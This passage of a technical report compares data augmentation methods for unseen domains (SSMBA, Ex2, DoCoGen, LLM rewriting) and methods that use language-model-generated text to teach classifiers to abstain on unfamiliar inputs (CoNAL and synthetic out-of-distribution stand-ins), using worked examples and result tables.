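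Replacing "plot" with "steering" moves the film-review sentence "The plot is unpredictable", labelled positive, into car reviews. The new sentence, "The steering is unpredictable", keeps the positive label. It is fluent, is clearly about a car, and differs from the original by one word. A classifier trained on film reviews would probably also label it positive, having learned that "unpredictable" is praise. The example therefore passes automatic checks on all four properties, even though its label is wrong. A correct conversion, such as "The steering is precise", also has to replace the adjective, which requires knowing what people like in a car.

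Such errors do more harm than random ones. Random mistakes in 5% of the labels partly cancel out, but if a program mislabels every car review containing "unpredictable", the classifier learns a rule that is false in the domain it is being prepared for. The original label may also be doubtful. *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, which repeats Turney's example, allows that an unpredictable plot could be neutral.

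### Judging whether a change keeps the meaning

Michel's thesis gives a criterion, developed for translation, for evaluating changed text. An adversarial change should preserve the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of the translation. Sentences with the same meaning should have translations with the same meaning, so if a change that preserves the source's meaning ruins the translation, the model is at fault.

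Let x be the source sentence, x̂ its changed version and y a reference translation. The framework needs a similarity score s between 0 and 1. The damage to the translation is the relative drop in its similarity to the reference:

d = [ s(y, translation of x) − s(y, translation of x̂) ] / s(y, translation of x)

If the translation does not get worse, d is 0. Michel recommends reporting d alongside the source similarity s(x, x̂). If a single number is needed, he adds the two. A sum above 1 means the translation lost more of its meaning than the source sentence did. For example, if the source similarity is 0.9 and the translation's score drops from 0.6 to 0.45, then d is 0.25 and the sum is 1.15.

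Human judgment is the standard for measuring similarity of meaning. Michel's raters scored sentence pairs from 0 (completely different meaning, or a meaningless sentence) to 5 (essentially the same meaning, with both sentences well formed). A score of 2 meant that some key information differed, and a score of 4 meant that some expressions were unnatural. Two people rated each of the 900 French pairs and 1,200 English pairs, and a third decided when they disagreed.

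Michel then compared the ratings with three automatic scores. chrF, which counts the short sequences of characters that two sentences share, had the highest correlation with the human ratings, at 0.59 in French and 0.50 in English. BLEU's correlations were 0.42 and 0.36. METEOR, which recognises some synonyms, reached 0.44 in French and 0.48 in English, and the English figure was not statistically significantly different from chrF's. These correlations are high enough to compare methods over many sentences, but too low to decide whether a single sentence has kept its meaning.

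Michel compared three attacks that each replaced up to three words, using chrF as the similarity score. The first could substitute any word, the second only one of the ten nearest words in the embedding space, and the third only a misspelling made by swapping letters. The table shows the results for one of his French-to-English systems, with all scores multiplied by 100.

| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Damage to translation | Sum |
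|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 74.3 | 25.6 | 99.9 |
| Ten nearest words | 77.6 | 15.2 | 92.8 |
| Swapped letters | 86.6 | 23.6 | 110.2 |

Only the misspellings consistently passed 100 across Michel's systems. In "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the unrestricted attack changed "Pourquoi" to "construisant" ("building"), and the nearest-word attack changed it to "interrogez" ("interrogate"). Swapping letters gave "Puorquoi", which a French reader still understands. A character-based score favours misspellings, however, and Michel found that METEOR rated the nearest-word changes higher in Czech and German, though not in French.

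Preserving meaning also mattered when the systems trained on the changed sentences. When the French system trained only on sentences with unrestricted changes, its score on ordinary text fell from 55.7 to 53.4, probably because many of those sentences no longer matched their translations. When it trained only on sentences with swapped letters, it scored 55.6, and the damage from letter-swapping attacks fell from 23.6 to 15.7. Mixing in the original sentences removed most of the harm from the unrestricted changes but did not make the system more resistant to misspellings.

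Requiring the new text to keep the original's meaning is too strict for a change of domain. "The plot is unpredictable" and "The steering is precise" mean different things, so raters would give the pair a low score even though both have the same label. An automatic score would do worse, because chrF ranks the mislabelled "The steering is unpredictable" above the correct version for sharing a long word with the original. Raters should instead read the new text without the old one and say which label it deserves in its new domain. Michel designed the framework to let others substitute their own measures for other tasks, so it allows this change.

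### Corrupting a text and filling it in again

The simplest of three workarounds avoids choosing a direction at all. Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020), in *SSMBA*, use a masked language model, which has learned to guess the missing words in a text. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a share of the words in a training example, hide most of them and replace a few with random words.
2. Have the masked language model fill the text in again, sampling from its predictions.
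3. Keep the original label, or have a classifier trained on the original data assign a new one.
4. Repeat, usually five times per example, and train on the old and new texts together.

Ng and colleagues treat realistic texts as a surface in the much larger space of all word sequences. Corrupting a text moves it off the surface, and the masked language model moves it back to a slightly different point. This works even though words are discrete, because every new example consists of real words in a plausible order.

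SSMBA needs no data from the target domain, so the classifiers in the experiments were not trained on text from the test domains. The masked language model may have been, because it was trained on a large collection of general text. The sentiment classifiers started from random word embeddings, so anything they learned about words missing from their own training data came from the masked language model.

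Ng and colleagues trained classifiers on one domain at a time, such as one category of Amazon products, and tested them on the others. The sentiment classifiers in the table are RNNs and CNNs, which are older kinds of network. ANLI has the same task as MNLI, but people wrote its examples to fool existing models. All figures are accuracies.

| Task | Familiar domains, without and with SSMBA | New domains, without and with SSMBA |
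|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, RNN | 70.2%, 71.0% | 66.2%, 67.3% |
| Sentiment, CNN | 71.7%, 72.1% | 67.6%, 68.3% |
| MNLI | 84.3%, 85.7% | 80.6%, 82.4% |
| ANLI | 42.5%, 48.5% | 43.8%, 43.8% |

SSMBA did at least as well on new domains as the other augmentation methods in the comparison, including swapping words at random and translating texts into another language and back. But it also raised accuracy on familiar domains. On MNLI, the gap between familiar and new domains narrowed only from 3.7 points to 3.3, so most of the gain came from better training in general. In translation from German to Romansh, a language with about 40,000 native speakers, SSMBA raised the score of a system trained mainly on official documents from 12.2 to 14.7 BLEU on blog posts.

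The procedure could produce the steering error. If it hides "plot" in "The plot is unpredictable", the model could fill the gap with "ending", "weather" or "steering". Relabelling the text with a classifier trained on film reviews would not fix the error, because that classifier has learned the film meaning of "unpredictable". The error is less likely in a full review, where the surrounding sentences are about a film and the model will mostly fill the gap with words that suit a film. But those sentences also keep the new texts close to the original domain.

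On reviews of baby clothing, accuracy on new domains was highest with 45% of the words corrupted, but even at 95% it stayed above that of a classifier with no augmentation. Hardly any of the original review can survive at that level. The new texts had soft labels, meaning that a trained classifier gave each class a probability, so the benefit may have come from that classifier's judgements on varied text. In sentence comparison, heavy corruption lowered accuracy below the baseline. Ng and colleagues also found that soft labels worked better than the original labels once the labelling classifier was good enough.

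### Writing more members of a rare class

*Neural Data Augmentation via Example Extrapolation* (Lee, Guu and colleagues, 2021) introduces Ex2, a method that divides the data into slices and aims to write new examples for the slices that have too few, starting from the few they have. A slice can be any subset the practitioner chooses. In the experiments, each slice is a class, such as all the requests to a digital assistant about tyre pressure.

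Ex2 trains a language model called T5 on the large slices. It takes, say, eleven examples from one slice, gives T5 ten of them, and trains it to write the eleventh. After many repetitions over many slices, T5 can continue a set of examples with another of the same kind. Given examples from a rare slice, it then writes as many new ones as necessary. Lee and colleagues hide the class names during this process so that T5 has to rely on what the examples have in common and cannot memorise what belongs to each name.

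The rare class already has some examples, so reweighting is possible, and the experiments include it as a baseline. The "repeated" column in the table shows the scores of a classifier trained on extra copies of the rare examples. All scores are for the rare classes only.

| Dataset and measure | Original data | Rare examples repeated | Ex2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 (assistant requests), macro F1 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 80.4 |
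| SNIPS (assistant requests), accuracy | 74.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% |
| FewRel-Open (relations between two named things), accuracy | 64.5% | 62.5% | 70.7% |

New examples clearly helped more than copies. The size of the gain on CLINC150 depends on the measure, and accuracy on the same rare classes rose only from 93.7% to 95.6%. The number of examples given to T5 at once also mattered. With only one, Ex2 amounts to paraphrasing, and it did no better than the baselines on CLINC150, presumably because a single sentence doesn't show which features may vary within the class.

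Much of Ex2's benefit seems to come from T5's pretraining. In a validation test on the relation data, accuracy on rare classes was 65.7% without augmentation and 69.2% with the largest T5 model. Weaker generators did worse than no augmentation, with accuracy falling to 55.3% for a smaller T5 and 46.2% for a large T5 with no pretraining.

Label errors were most noticeable on SNIPS, which has only seven classes. T5 had six to learn from, and it sometimes wrote a request that belonged to one of those six but labelled it as the rare class. For example, it labelled "play me something close by neylandville" as a restaurant booking. Accuracy on the rare classes still rose by 20 points. Lee and colleagues advise against using Ex2 in a live product unless people check the new examples first.

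Given ten positive car reviews, Ex2 might well write "The steering is precise", because the examples would show how people praise cars. But someone must already have found and labelled those reviews, so the target is not unseen in this report's terms, despite the word "extrapolation" in the method's name. The FewRel-Open scores do average over four sources of text, and only Wikipedia supplied training data, but the average does not show how much of the gain came from the other three.

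### Rewriting a text for a named domain

*DoCoGen* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2022) changes a text's domain directly by generating a domain counterfactual, a version of the text that belongs to another domain but is otherwise the same, including its label. One of the paper's examples turns "The direction of this film is excellent" into "The service on this flight is excellent".

The program first decides which words to remove. For a word w and a domain D, it calculates

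ρ(w, D) = P(D ∣ w) · [ 1 − H(D ∣ w) / log N ]

P(D ∣ w) is the probability that a text containing w comes from D, assuming that all N domains are equally common. H is the entropy, which is highest when w is equally common in every domain, so the bracket is close to 1 for a word found in only one domain and close to 0 for a word spread evenly across all of them. The masking score is ρ for the old domain minus ρ for the new one. In Calderon and colleagues' worked example, the program removes words that score above 0.08.

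Suppose there are only two domains, films and cars, and "plot" belongs to films 95% of the time. Its entropy is 29% of the maximum, so ρ is 0.95 × 0.71 = 0.68 for films and 0.05 × 0.71 = 0.04 for cars. The masking score is 0.64, and the program removes the word. If "unpredictable" belongs to films 60% of the time, its score is about 0.006, and the program keeps it. The program would remove "unpredictable" only if it were almost three times as common in film reviews as in car reviews.

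DoCoGen's score measures how unevenly a word is spread over the domains, but a word can be common in both domains and be positive in one and negative in the other. DoCoGen would therefore be prone to write "The steering is unpredictable". It does replace domain-specific words of judgement. For example, it changes a slightly "bent" knife in a kitchen review into a slightly "flimsy" iPod.

A T5 model fills the gaps using the remaining words and a vector that represents the new domain. It learns to do this from unlabelled text alone, by restoring words removed from texts in each domain. An optional filter, which does not check the label, then discards a rewrite if a classifier assigns it to the wrong domain, if it has fewer than four words, or if less than a quarter of its words overlap with the original.

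Calderon and colleagues had five raters check 60 rewrites of 20 reviews, along with the originals. The raters judged that 93% of the rewrites belonged to the intended domain and that 80% deserved the original label. They judged the label correct for only 88% of the original reviews, so rewriting accounts for roughly 8 points of the 20-point shortfall, though that difference is uncertain with so few reviews. An earlier kind of generator kept the label 46% of the time, about what guessing between two labels would achieve.

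The sentiment experiments used 100 labelled reviews from one domain and 16 rewrites of each. At the rate the raters found, readers would dispute the labels of about 320 of the 1,600 rewrites. Calderon and colleagues ran two versions of the test. In the first, the target was one of the four domains whose unlabelled text DoCoGen was trained on. In the second, the targets were books and restaurants. DoCoGen had no text from either, so it rewrote the reviews for the four domains it was trained on.

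| Training data | Target's unlabelled text available | Target unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 78.8% | 80.5% |
| Random words removed and refilled | 79.0% | 81.5% |
| DoCoGen | 81.5% | 82.1% |
| DoCoGen with filter | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| Similar labelled reviews from the target added | 86.6% | 85.8% |

The second row of the table follows the approach of Ng and colleagues, so it can be roughly compared with DoCoGen. On unseen domains, removing and refilling random words gained 1.0 point, and DoCoGen with its filter gained 2.3, a modest but consistent advantage across all eight pairs of source and target domains. Real labelled reviews from the target domain gained 5.3 points.

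A second task was to recognise the purpose of messages in technical discussions, such as asking for information or offering an answer. DoCoGen's filter did not help here. Without it, DoCoGen raised the average F1 from 71.6 to 75.4 when the target's text was available and from 70.7 to 74.6 when it was not. The gains are almost identical, so rewriting towards the target seems to have added little beyond rewriting towards several other domains. Similarly, Yue and colleagues found that for street scenes the number of styles mattered more than their resemblance to real streets.

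In tests on two source domains, DoCoGen stopped helping once there was enough labelled data for a classifier trained only on the original reviews to be more than 85% accurate.

What each method needs determines whether the new domain counts as unseen:

| Use of the method | Needed from the new domain | Is the domain unseen? |
|---|---|---|
| SSMBA | Nothing | Yes, for the classifier, but perhaps not for the masked language model |
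| Ex2 | Five or ten labelled examples in the experiments | No |
| DoCoGen, rewriting for the target | Unlabelled text | No |
| DoCoGen, rewriting for other domains | Nothing | Yes, except perhaps in T5's pretraining |

### Rewriting with large language models

A large language model can rewrite a film review as a car review from a short instruction, without being given any car reviews. Its training data probably included many, so it may remove "unpredictable", which would be a criticism of a car. This method doesn't need the unlabelled text that DoCoGen does, but the domain is then new to the classifier and not to the language model.

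Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, use such rewrites in distillation, where a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each training text several times, varying features such as its register, sentence structure, length and domain vocabulary. The procedure rejects any rewrite that would change the label. The teacher then classifies all the versions of a text, and the average disagreement D between its answers sets a weight:

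w = exp(−D/τ)

With τ at 0.5, a text has a weight of 0.82 if the teacher's answers barely vary (D = 0.1) and 0.14 if they vary widely (D = 1). The student therefore imitates the teacher mainly on texts where the teacher's answers depend little on style.

The method was the most accurate on 15 of 16 out-of-distribution tests. Compared with standard distillation, it gained an average of 4.3 points on inference between sentences and 14.9 points on question answering. The gain on inference is close to DoCoGen's on technical messages, and the gain on question answering is much larger, but the tasks and starting points differ. The comparison with standard distillation also does not separate the effect of the rewrites from that of the weights.

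The weights do little to protect against a wrong label. Suppose "The steering is unpredictable" gets past the rejection step with its positive label, and the teacher correctly classifies it as negative. This differs from the teacher's answer on the film version, so the teacher's weight falls for every version of that text, and its correct answer loses most of its influence. The second part of the student's loss compares the student's answer with the stored label. This part does not have that weight, so the wrong label keeps its full influence.

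The step that rejects bad rewrites is therefore important, but language models judge labels more reliably on some datasets than on others. *Transplant Then Regenerate* (2025) had a language model predict the labels of both augmented and original texts. On the original texts, its predictions matched the dataset's labels 95.0% of the time for film reviews and 95.4% for requests to an assistant, but only 67.5% for TREC, a set of questions sorted by the kind of answer they need. A filter based on these predictions would reject about a third of the original TREC questions. Some of those questions may be mislabelled, but the filter's rejection rate would still be a poor measure of how many rewrites are bad.

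Human checks are rarer and smaller. *Structure-Preserving Document-Level Data Augmentation via Discourse Parsing* (2026) reports a manual check of 100 altered Chinese documents in which one sentence serves as the summary. The summary was judged still valid in 96 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be from 90% to 98%. The criterion was lenient, since the sentence only had to capture the main topic or an important aspect of the new document. In a separate check of 200 documents in four languages, 81.5% kept the main logical relations between their parts. This check did not test whether a label stays correct when a text is moved to another domain.

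Sentiment transfer, the reverse of domain transfer, changes a review's sentiment but keeps its subject. Results on this task show how hard it is to change one property of a text and leave the rest alone. In *Policy Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (2025), human raters scored rewrites for fluency, preservation of content and strength of the new sentiment. Only 45.3% of rewrites by the paper's system scored at least 4 on all three, compared with 41.0% and 26% for two earlier systems and 78% for rewrites by people.

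Some methods try to preserve the label by keeping particular words unchanged. In *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025), a specialised model marks the important terms in a medical note, and a general language model rewrites the note around them. This is sensible when the result is still a medical note, because a diagnosis means the same in both versions. In another domain, the same words can change the label. For example, keeping "unpredictable" when turning a film review into a car review can turn praise into criticism.

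Work within a single domain suggests a more promising approach. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for rewriting a text to flip its label, for example by changing "This movie is great" to "This movie is boring". In one version, the language model first lists the words responsible for the label, then edits as few of them as possible. A program for changing domains could start with the same list, but use it to identify the opinion that the new text must express in different words.

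Another option is to take real inputs from the target domain and have a strong model write the outputs, so that no text needs to be moved. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) tests this on summaries. A smaller model learned from a teacher's outputs on texts from either the source or the target domain, and a judge compared its summaries of target texts with others. With the same teacher, its win rate was 62.9% after training on source texts and 78.5% after training on target texts. Using 90% less of this data made almost no difference. Because the input texts are real, they cannot drift out of the domain, but a practitioner needs some of them before training, which makes this method domain adaptation.

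## Language models asked to imagine what a classifier has not seen

Rewriting a film review as a car review is risky because the original label may no longer be correct. A classifier that only has to detect unfamiliar text and pass it to a person can learn from examples without that label. Xu, Ren and Jia (2022), in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, train classifiers this way on examples that a language model generates. Their method, CoNAL, handles classes missing from the training set. For example, a news classifier trained on world, sports and business reports should abstain when it receives a report about science, because none of its three labels is correct.

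### Naming the missing classes and writing examples

An invented example is useful if it looks like the training data but belongs to a new class. If a classifier was trained on news that includes sports, an encyclopedia paragraph would not look like its training data, and a paraphrased sports report would not belong to a new class. CoNAL tries to meet both conditions by using two prompts.

The first prompt contains the instruction "Generate a diverse list of news genres" and the start of a list containing the known classes. GPT-3 continues the list. A single continuation tends to stay within a narrow group of classes, so the researchers combine five. They then use a thesaurus to remove synonyms of the known classes.

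The second prompt goes to a smaller model, GPT-J. It contains one real example of each known class, followed by a new label with no example. In the test that holds out science and technology, one such prompt has these parts:

| Label | Text |
|---|---|
| Business | A hotel company appoints a new chief executive |
| Sports | Two quarterbacks are candidates for the Hall of Fame |
| World | Afghan warlords may threaten an election |
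| Entertainment | Left blank for GPT-J to write |

One published text for "entertainment" in this test introduces the film *Jersey Girl* and summarises its plot. It could pass for a short news item and fits none of the three known classes. A text for "technology" is less successful because it is a business story about Yahoo Japan's plan to buy a majority stake in another company.

The researchers remove the held-out class's name from GPT-3's list in case GPT-3 had seen the test data. They think this probably makes CoNAL look worse than it is, but the effect is small because similar names stayed on the list, such as "technology" when the missing class was "Sci/Tech" and "despair" when it was "sadness". GPT-J doesn't seem to have copied the test set, since only 1.3% of the seven-word sequences in its news texts also appear in that set, compared with 6.7% for real texts from the held-out classes.

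### A loss that tolerates bad examples

The classifier's confidence c(x) is the highest probability that it gives to any known class. CoNAL trains it to lower

average of ℓ(x, y) + λ · average of max( 0, c(x′) − c(x) )

where x is a real text with label y, x′ is an invented text, and ℓ is the ordinary classification loss. Xu and colleagues set λ to 1 and compare each of 40 real texts with each of 40 invented ones at every step. Suppose the confidence is 0.90 on an invented text and 0.97 and 0.80 on two real ones. The first pair adds nothing to the loss and the second adds 0.10, so their average is 0.05. The classifier only has to be less confident on invented texts than on real ones. It does not have to be completely unsure about them.

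This tolerance matters because many of the invented texts belong to known classes. The researchers read 100 from each of the four news tests and found that only 41% belonged to a new class and about half belonged to a known one. An earlier loss, Outlier Exposure, trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on every invented text, including the sports reports.

On TREC-10, a question dataset, Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy on the known classes from 96.6% to 71.3%, while the contrastive loss kept it at 96.4%. TREC-10 has only about 2,800 training questions, so the 100,000 invented ones outweighed them.

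### Two measures and four datasets

The main measure is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve (AUAC). The researchers rank the test texts by the classifier's confidence and measure its accuracy on the most confident share as that share grows to 100%. Any prediction for a text from a new class counts as wrong. AUAC is the average accuracy over all the shares.

Suppose a classifier labels three texts from known classes correctly and is also given one from a new class, which it gets wrong. If the new text has the lowest confidence, accuracy on the one, two, three and four most confident texts is 100%, 100%, 100% and 75%, an average of 94%. If it has the highest confidence, accuracy is 0%, 50%, 67% and 75%, an average of 48%.

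AUROC here measures how well a classifier's confidence separates known classes from new ones. It is 100% if every text from a known class gets higher confidence than every text from a new class, 0% if the reverse is true, and 50% for guessing. It does not measure whether the known texts get the right labels.

| Dataset | AUAC, ordinary training | AUAC, CoNAL | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, CoNAL |
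|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-10 (questions) | 89.2 | 94.3 | 76.6 | 90.8 |
| AGNews (news) | 87.9 | 90.5 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| Emotion (tweets) | 90.3 | 93.4 | 85.0 | 93.4 |
| TACRED (relations between named things) | 89.6 | 91.1 | 46.3 | 50.9 |
| Average | 89.3 | 92.3 | 71.1 | 79.4 |

Xu and colleagues report average gains over the best earlier method on each metric. AUAC rose 2.3 points over contrastive training, which pushes the classes apart in the network's features, and AUROC rose 5.5 points over kFolden, a group of classifiers that each train without one of the classes.

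The TACRED scores are hard to interpret. According to the paper's appendix, about 80% of the test examples come from new classes. A perfect ranking of that mix would have an AUAC of only 52, so the scores near 90 must come from a different mix.

Changing the source of the unfamiliar text shows how much the imagined classes contributed. All rows after the first use the contrastive loss.

| Unfamiliar text in training | Average AUAC |
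|---|---|
| None | 89.3 |
| Wikipedia articles | 90.3 |
| Invented, without naming a new class | 91.8 |
| Invented for classes on GPT-3's list (CoNAL) | 92.3 |
| Invented for the true missing class | 92.7 |
| Real texts from the missing class | 94.8 |

Naming new classes accounts for only 0.5 points of CoNAL's 3.0-point gain over ordinary training. Knowing the true names would add another 0.4 points and having real texts would add 2.1 more, so the weak step is writing the texts. On AGNews, 82% of GPT-3's labels were new classes, but the share of new-class examples was half that among the texts GPT-J wrote for those labels.

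The method needs fairly few invented texts, since 1,000 were enough to raise AUAC on all four datasets. But using a larger classifier helps about as much. With ordinary training, RoBERTa-large scored 2.8 points higher than the smaller BERT-base.

### Stand-ins for datasets chosen in advance

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) generates stand-ins for whole foreign datasets. It tests nine pairs of a familiar and a foreign dataset. In four pairs, the classifier detects toxic comments, and the familiar data is Civil Comments. In another four, the classifier detects harmful chatbot answers, and the familiar data is a part of BeaverTails with questions about unethical but non-violent behaviour. The ninth pair is for a reward model.

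Llama 3 70B Instruct writes texts that stand in for the data the classifier has not seen. For distant data such as maths problems, it first writes sample questions, which are then used as examples in a second prompt. For closer data, the prompt uses real familiar texts as examples. In the first eight pairs, the classifier learns "foreign" as a third label in addition to the usual two.

The false-positive rate in the next table is the share of foreign texts that the classifier accepts as familiar when its cut-off is set to accept 95% of familiar texts. The baselines are four scores, such as the highest class probability, from a classifier trained only on familiar texts. The table gives the best of the four for each pair.

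| Familiar data | Foreign data | Best baseline | Generated stand-ins | Real foreign data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | GSM8K (maths problems) | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Civil Comments | MBPP (Python problems) | 80.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Civil Comments | SST-2 (film reviews) | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen (subtly toxic statements) | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| BeaverTails | GSM8K | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
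| BeaverTails | MBPP | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

The improvements are large, but the researchers wrote their prompts with the test sets in mind, and the baselines had no such information. For GSM8K, they ask for word problems about a named person, with the final answer after four hash signs, the marker that GSM8K uses. In the BeaverTails tests, the classifier reads answers as well as questions, so it could reject GSM8K by that marker alone. For ToxiGen, they ask for slur-free toxic statements about a list of minority groups, which nearly describes the dataset.

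The synthetic examples match the real data less closely for film reviews. The real set, SST-2, includes fragments such as "oozing, chilling and heart-warming", while the published synthetic examples are mostly plain, complete judgements about the acting or plot. This may be why a classifier trained on synthetic examples let through 10.2% of SST-2, while one trained on real data let through almost none.

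Another possible shortcut is to recognise machine writing. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) treats machine-written text as a compact region that a detector can learn, and human writing as much more widely scattered. People wrote the Civil Comments and a language model wrote the stand-ins, so the classifier could have learned this difference. It would then reject many ToxiGen statements whatever their content, because GPT-3 wrote them. The shortcut cannot explain the results on GSM8K or SST-2, because people wrote those texts.

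One experiment comes closer to testing an unexpected domain. A classifier trained with stand-ins for ToxiGen and GSM8K, but none for MBPP, also had a false-positive rate of zero on MBPP. Examples of maths were evidently enough to make it reject code. But code is so unlike a news comment that this result is little evidence of how the classifier would perform on domains closer to news comments.

Learning to abstain can also make the classifier worse at its original task. On familiar BeaverTails data, accuracy fell from 83.5% without the third label to 68.9% after training with stand-ins for sexual content, drugs and weapons. Using a second classifier to detect foreign text, and keeping the original for the labels, avoids this loss. On Civil Comments, this two-classifier setup detected foreign text about as well as the three-label classifier.

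The reward model in the ninth pair, Starling-RM-7B, scores the better answer higher in 98% of chat comparisons but only 58% of reasoning ones. Abbas and colleagues left it unchanged and trained one extra layer to distinguish the two categories. The layer was right 94.8% of the time with generated examples and 95.2% with real ones, but the paper gives no baseline or false-positive rate for this pair. A developer could use the layer to discard scores for maths and code answers, but this wouldn't improve the scores, and the developer would have to know in advance that the reward model is weak in those areas.

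### Abstaining and answering

An invented example used to teach a classifier to abstain only has to come from outside the classifier's training domain. For instance, "The steering is unpredictable" can help teach a film-review classifier to pass car reviews to a person, and nobody has to decide whether the sentence is praise. Teaching the classifier to label car reviews itself would also require the correct label for the sentence.

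CoNAL's news texts would make poor labeled training examples, because at least 59% of them don't belong to the class GPT-J was supposed to write about. They still raised AUAC when the classifier only learned to be less confident on them.

A classifier can sometimes label foreign text correctly. This is impossible in CoNAL's tests, where the foreign text comes from new classes and no available label fits it. But a ToxiGen statement is still either toxic or not, so a classifier trained on Civil Comments may label it correctly. Abbas and colleagues examined 145 ToxiGen statements that their classifier had failed to reject. It had given the right toxicity label to 111 of them, or 77%, although all 145 count as failures in the false-positive rate.

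Whether to abstain then depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a classifier is right about 70% of the texts in a new domain, rejecting 100 of them prevents 30 errors and gives up 70 correct answers. Leaving aside the cost of having people label the rejected texts, abstaining is worthwhile only if an error does at least 2.3 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

A classifier can do better by abstaining on texts it is unsure how to label than on texts that look foreign. In another experiment, Abbas and colleagues removed the most suspicious texts and measured the error rate on the rest, averaged over different cut-offs. With ToxiGen as the foreign data, removing the texts that looked most foreign gave an average error rate of 11.9%, against 15.9% for the best baseline. But on both closely related BeaverTails pairs, removing the texts with the lowest class probability gave slightly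 lower average error rates (16.7% against 17.3%, and 14.3% against 15.5%).

On the first of those pairs, when each rule removed a fifth of all texts, the low-probability rule caught only 27% of the foreign texts, while the foreignness rule caught 44%. The low-probability rule also removed many familiar texts. The researchers call those removals mistaken, but the classifier would presumably have mislabelled some of those texts, and removing them also lowers the error rate.

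### What language models tend to propose

CoNAL's list can only contain classes that the language model generates. If a class appears in one list out of 1,000, the chance that at least one list includes it is 0.5% for five independent lists and about 10% for 100. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that outliers that language models don't predict may still confuse a classifier trained with CoNAL.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, ran an experiment close to CoNAL's first step. He gave 105 language models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each, and asked for one word. In 28 of the 96 categories, at least 80% of the answers were the same. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees. Using several models may not add much variety, because models that avoid the most common answer tend to choose the same second one. Of the condiment answers other than ketchup, 91% were mustard.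 The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data.

Word frequency alone does not explain these favourites. Among the answers the models gave, the top answer was also the most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 categories. Its average share was 63%, compared with the 12% expected if the models had chosen among those answers in proportion to word frequency. In models with published intermediate versions, the largest shift towards the common answers came from fine-tuning on example responses. Lightly tuned models gave the most unusual answers, so they may be better at proposing missing classes.

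Asking for a list should also produce more variety than asking for one word. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, but the models also made 36 other comparisons, including to a pickpocket and a glacier. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors. The models could therefore produce many ideas that they did not choose when they gave a single answer.

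Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute earlier evidence that language models give nearly identical answers. Jiang and colleagues had treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 20–32% of pairs expressing different ideas in response to the same prompt also score above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' own pairs did so two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence. Changing the prompt reliably increased measured diversity, which suggests that better prompts could also lengthen a list of missing classes.

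Variety among a model's answers does not show whether they cover what people write. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) tested this coverage for five open models. They counted a human response as covered if the embedding of a model response lay within a fixed distance of its own. For comparison, they did the same with an equally large sample of other people's responses.

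| Task | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1.0 | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for an object | 20.8% | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Words with unrelated meanings | 22.0% | 55.2% | 89.4% |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 39.9% | 53.4% | 88.5% |

The models fell furthest behind on unusual responses. In the fan fiction, the passages they missed were more likely to have fragmentary prose or characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Combining the models' outputs added little, and the combined set still covered less than the human sample. The models had only 7 to 32 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to the strongest current models, though the larger models in the test had no consistent advantage. If the same pattern holds for genres, a generated list will miss mostly the unusual ones, which a practitioner is also unlikely to think of.

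Some of the narrowing may happen before fine-tuning. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, gave models the first three to five tokens (words or parts of words) of texts from their own training data and compared the continuations with the real ones. They measured the effective number of different continuations as

exp[ H(K_XY / n) − H(K_X / n) ], with H(A) = −Tr(A log A)

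K_X contains the similarity between each pair of the n openings, and K_XY contains the similarity between each pair of openings with their continuations included. exp H is 1 when all n texts are identical and n when they have nothing in common. Subtracting the entropy of the openings leaves the variety added by the continuations.

For OLMo, the effective number was 339 in the training data, 297 when the model sampled freely, and 219 when it always chose the most likely token. With free sampling, the effective numbers for Pythia and GPT-Neo, which have had no chat training, were each about 8% below those for their training data. The continuations were only two to four tokens long, so this is indirect evidence about whole genres.

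Wu and Farnia propose generating several outputs for each input and giving more weight to the rarer kinds. Reweighting can correct the proportions, but it cannot add a genre the model never produced.

Larger generated datasets have similar gaps. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports a lexical diversity score of 89.2 for human responses and 79.6 for generated ones, and vocabulary grows much faster in the human text. The gap in semantic diversity was smaller, at 0.971 against 0.951. *Privasis* (2026) builds a dataset of invented personal records with a step designed to preserve diversity, but its profiles still under-represent several groups, including East Asian and Hispanic people, compared with real populations.

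*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) avoids the loss of diversity by having a language model rewrite real examples. The rewritten data was slightly more diverse than the original, while a dataset generated from scratch formed dense clusters. However, the method needs real text to rewrite, and there is none from an unseen domain.

Missing names in a generated list of classes do less harm when the classifier only has to abstain, since CoNAL did almost as well without the unseen class's true name as with it.

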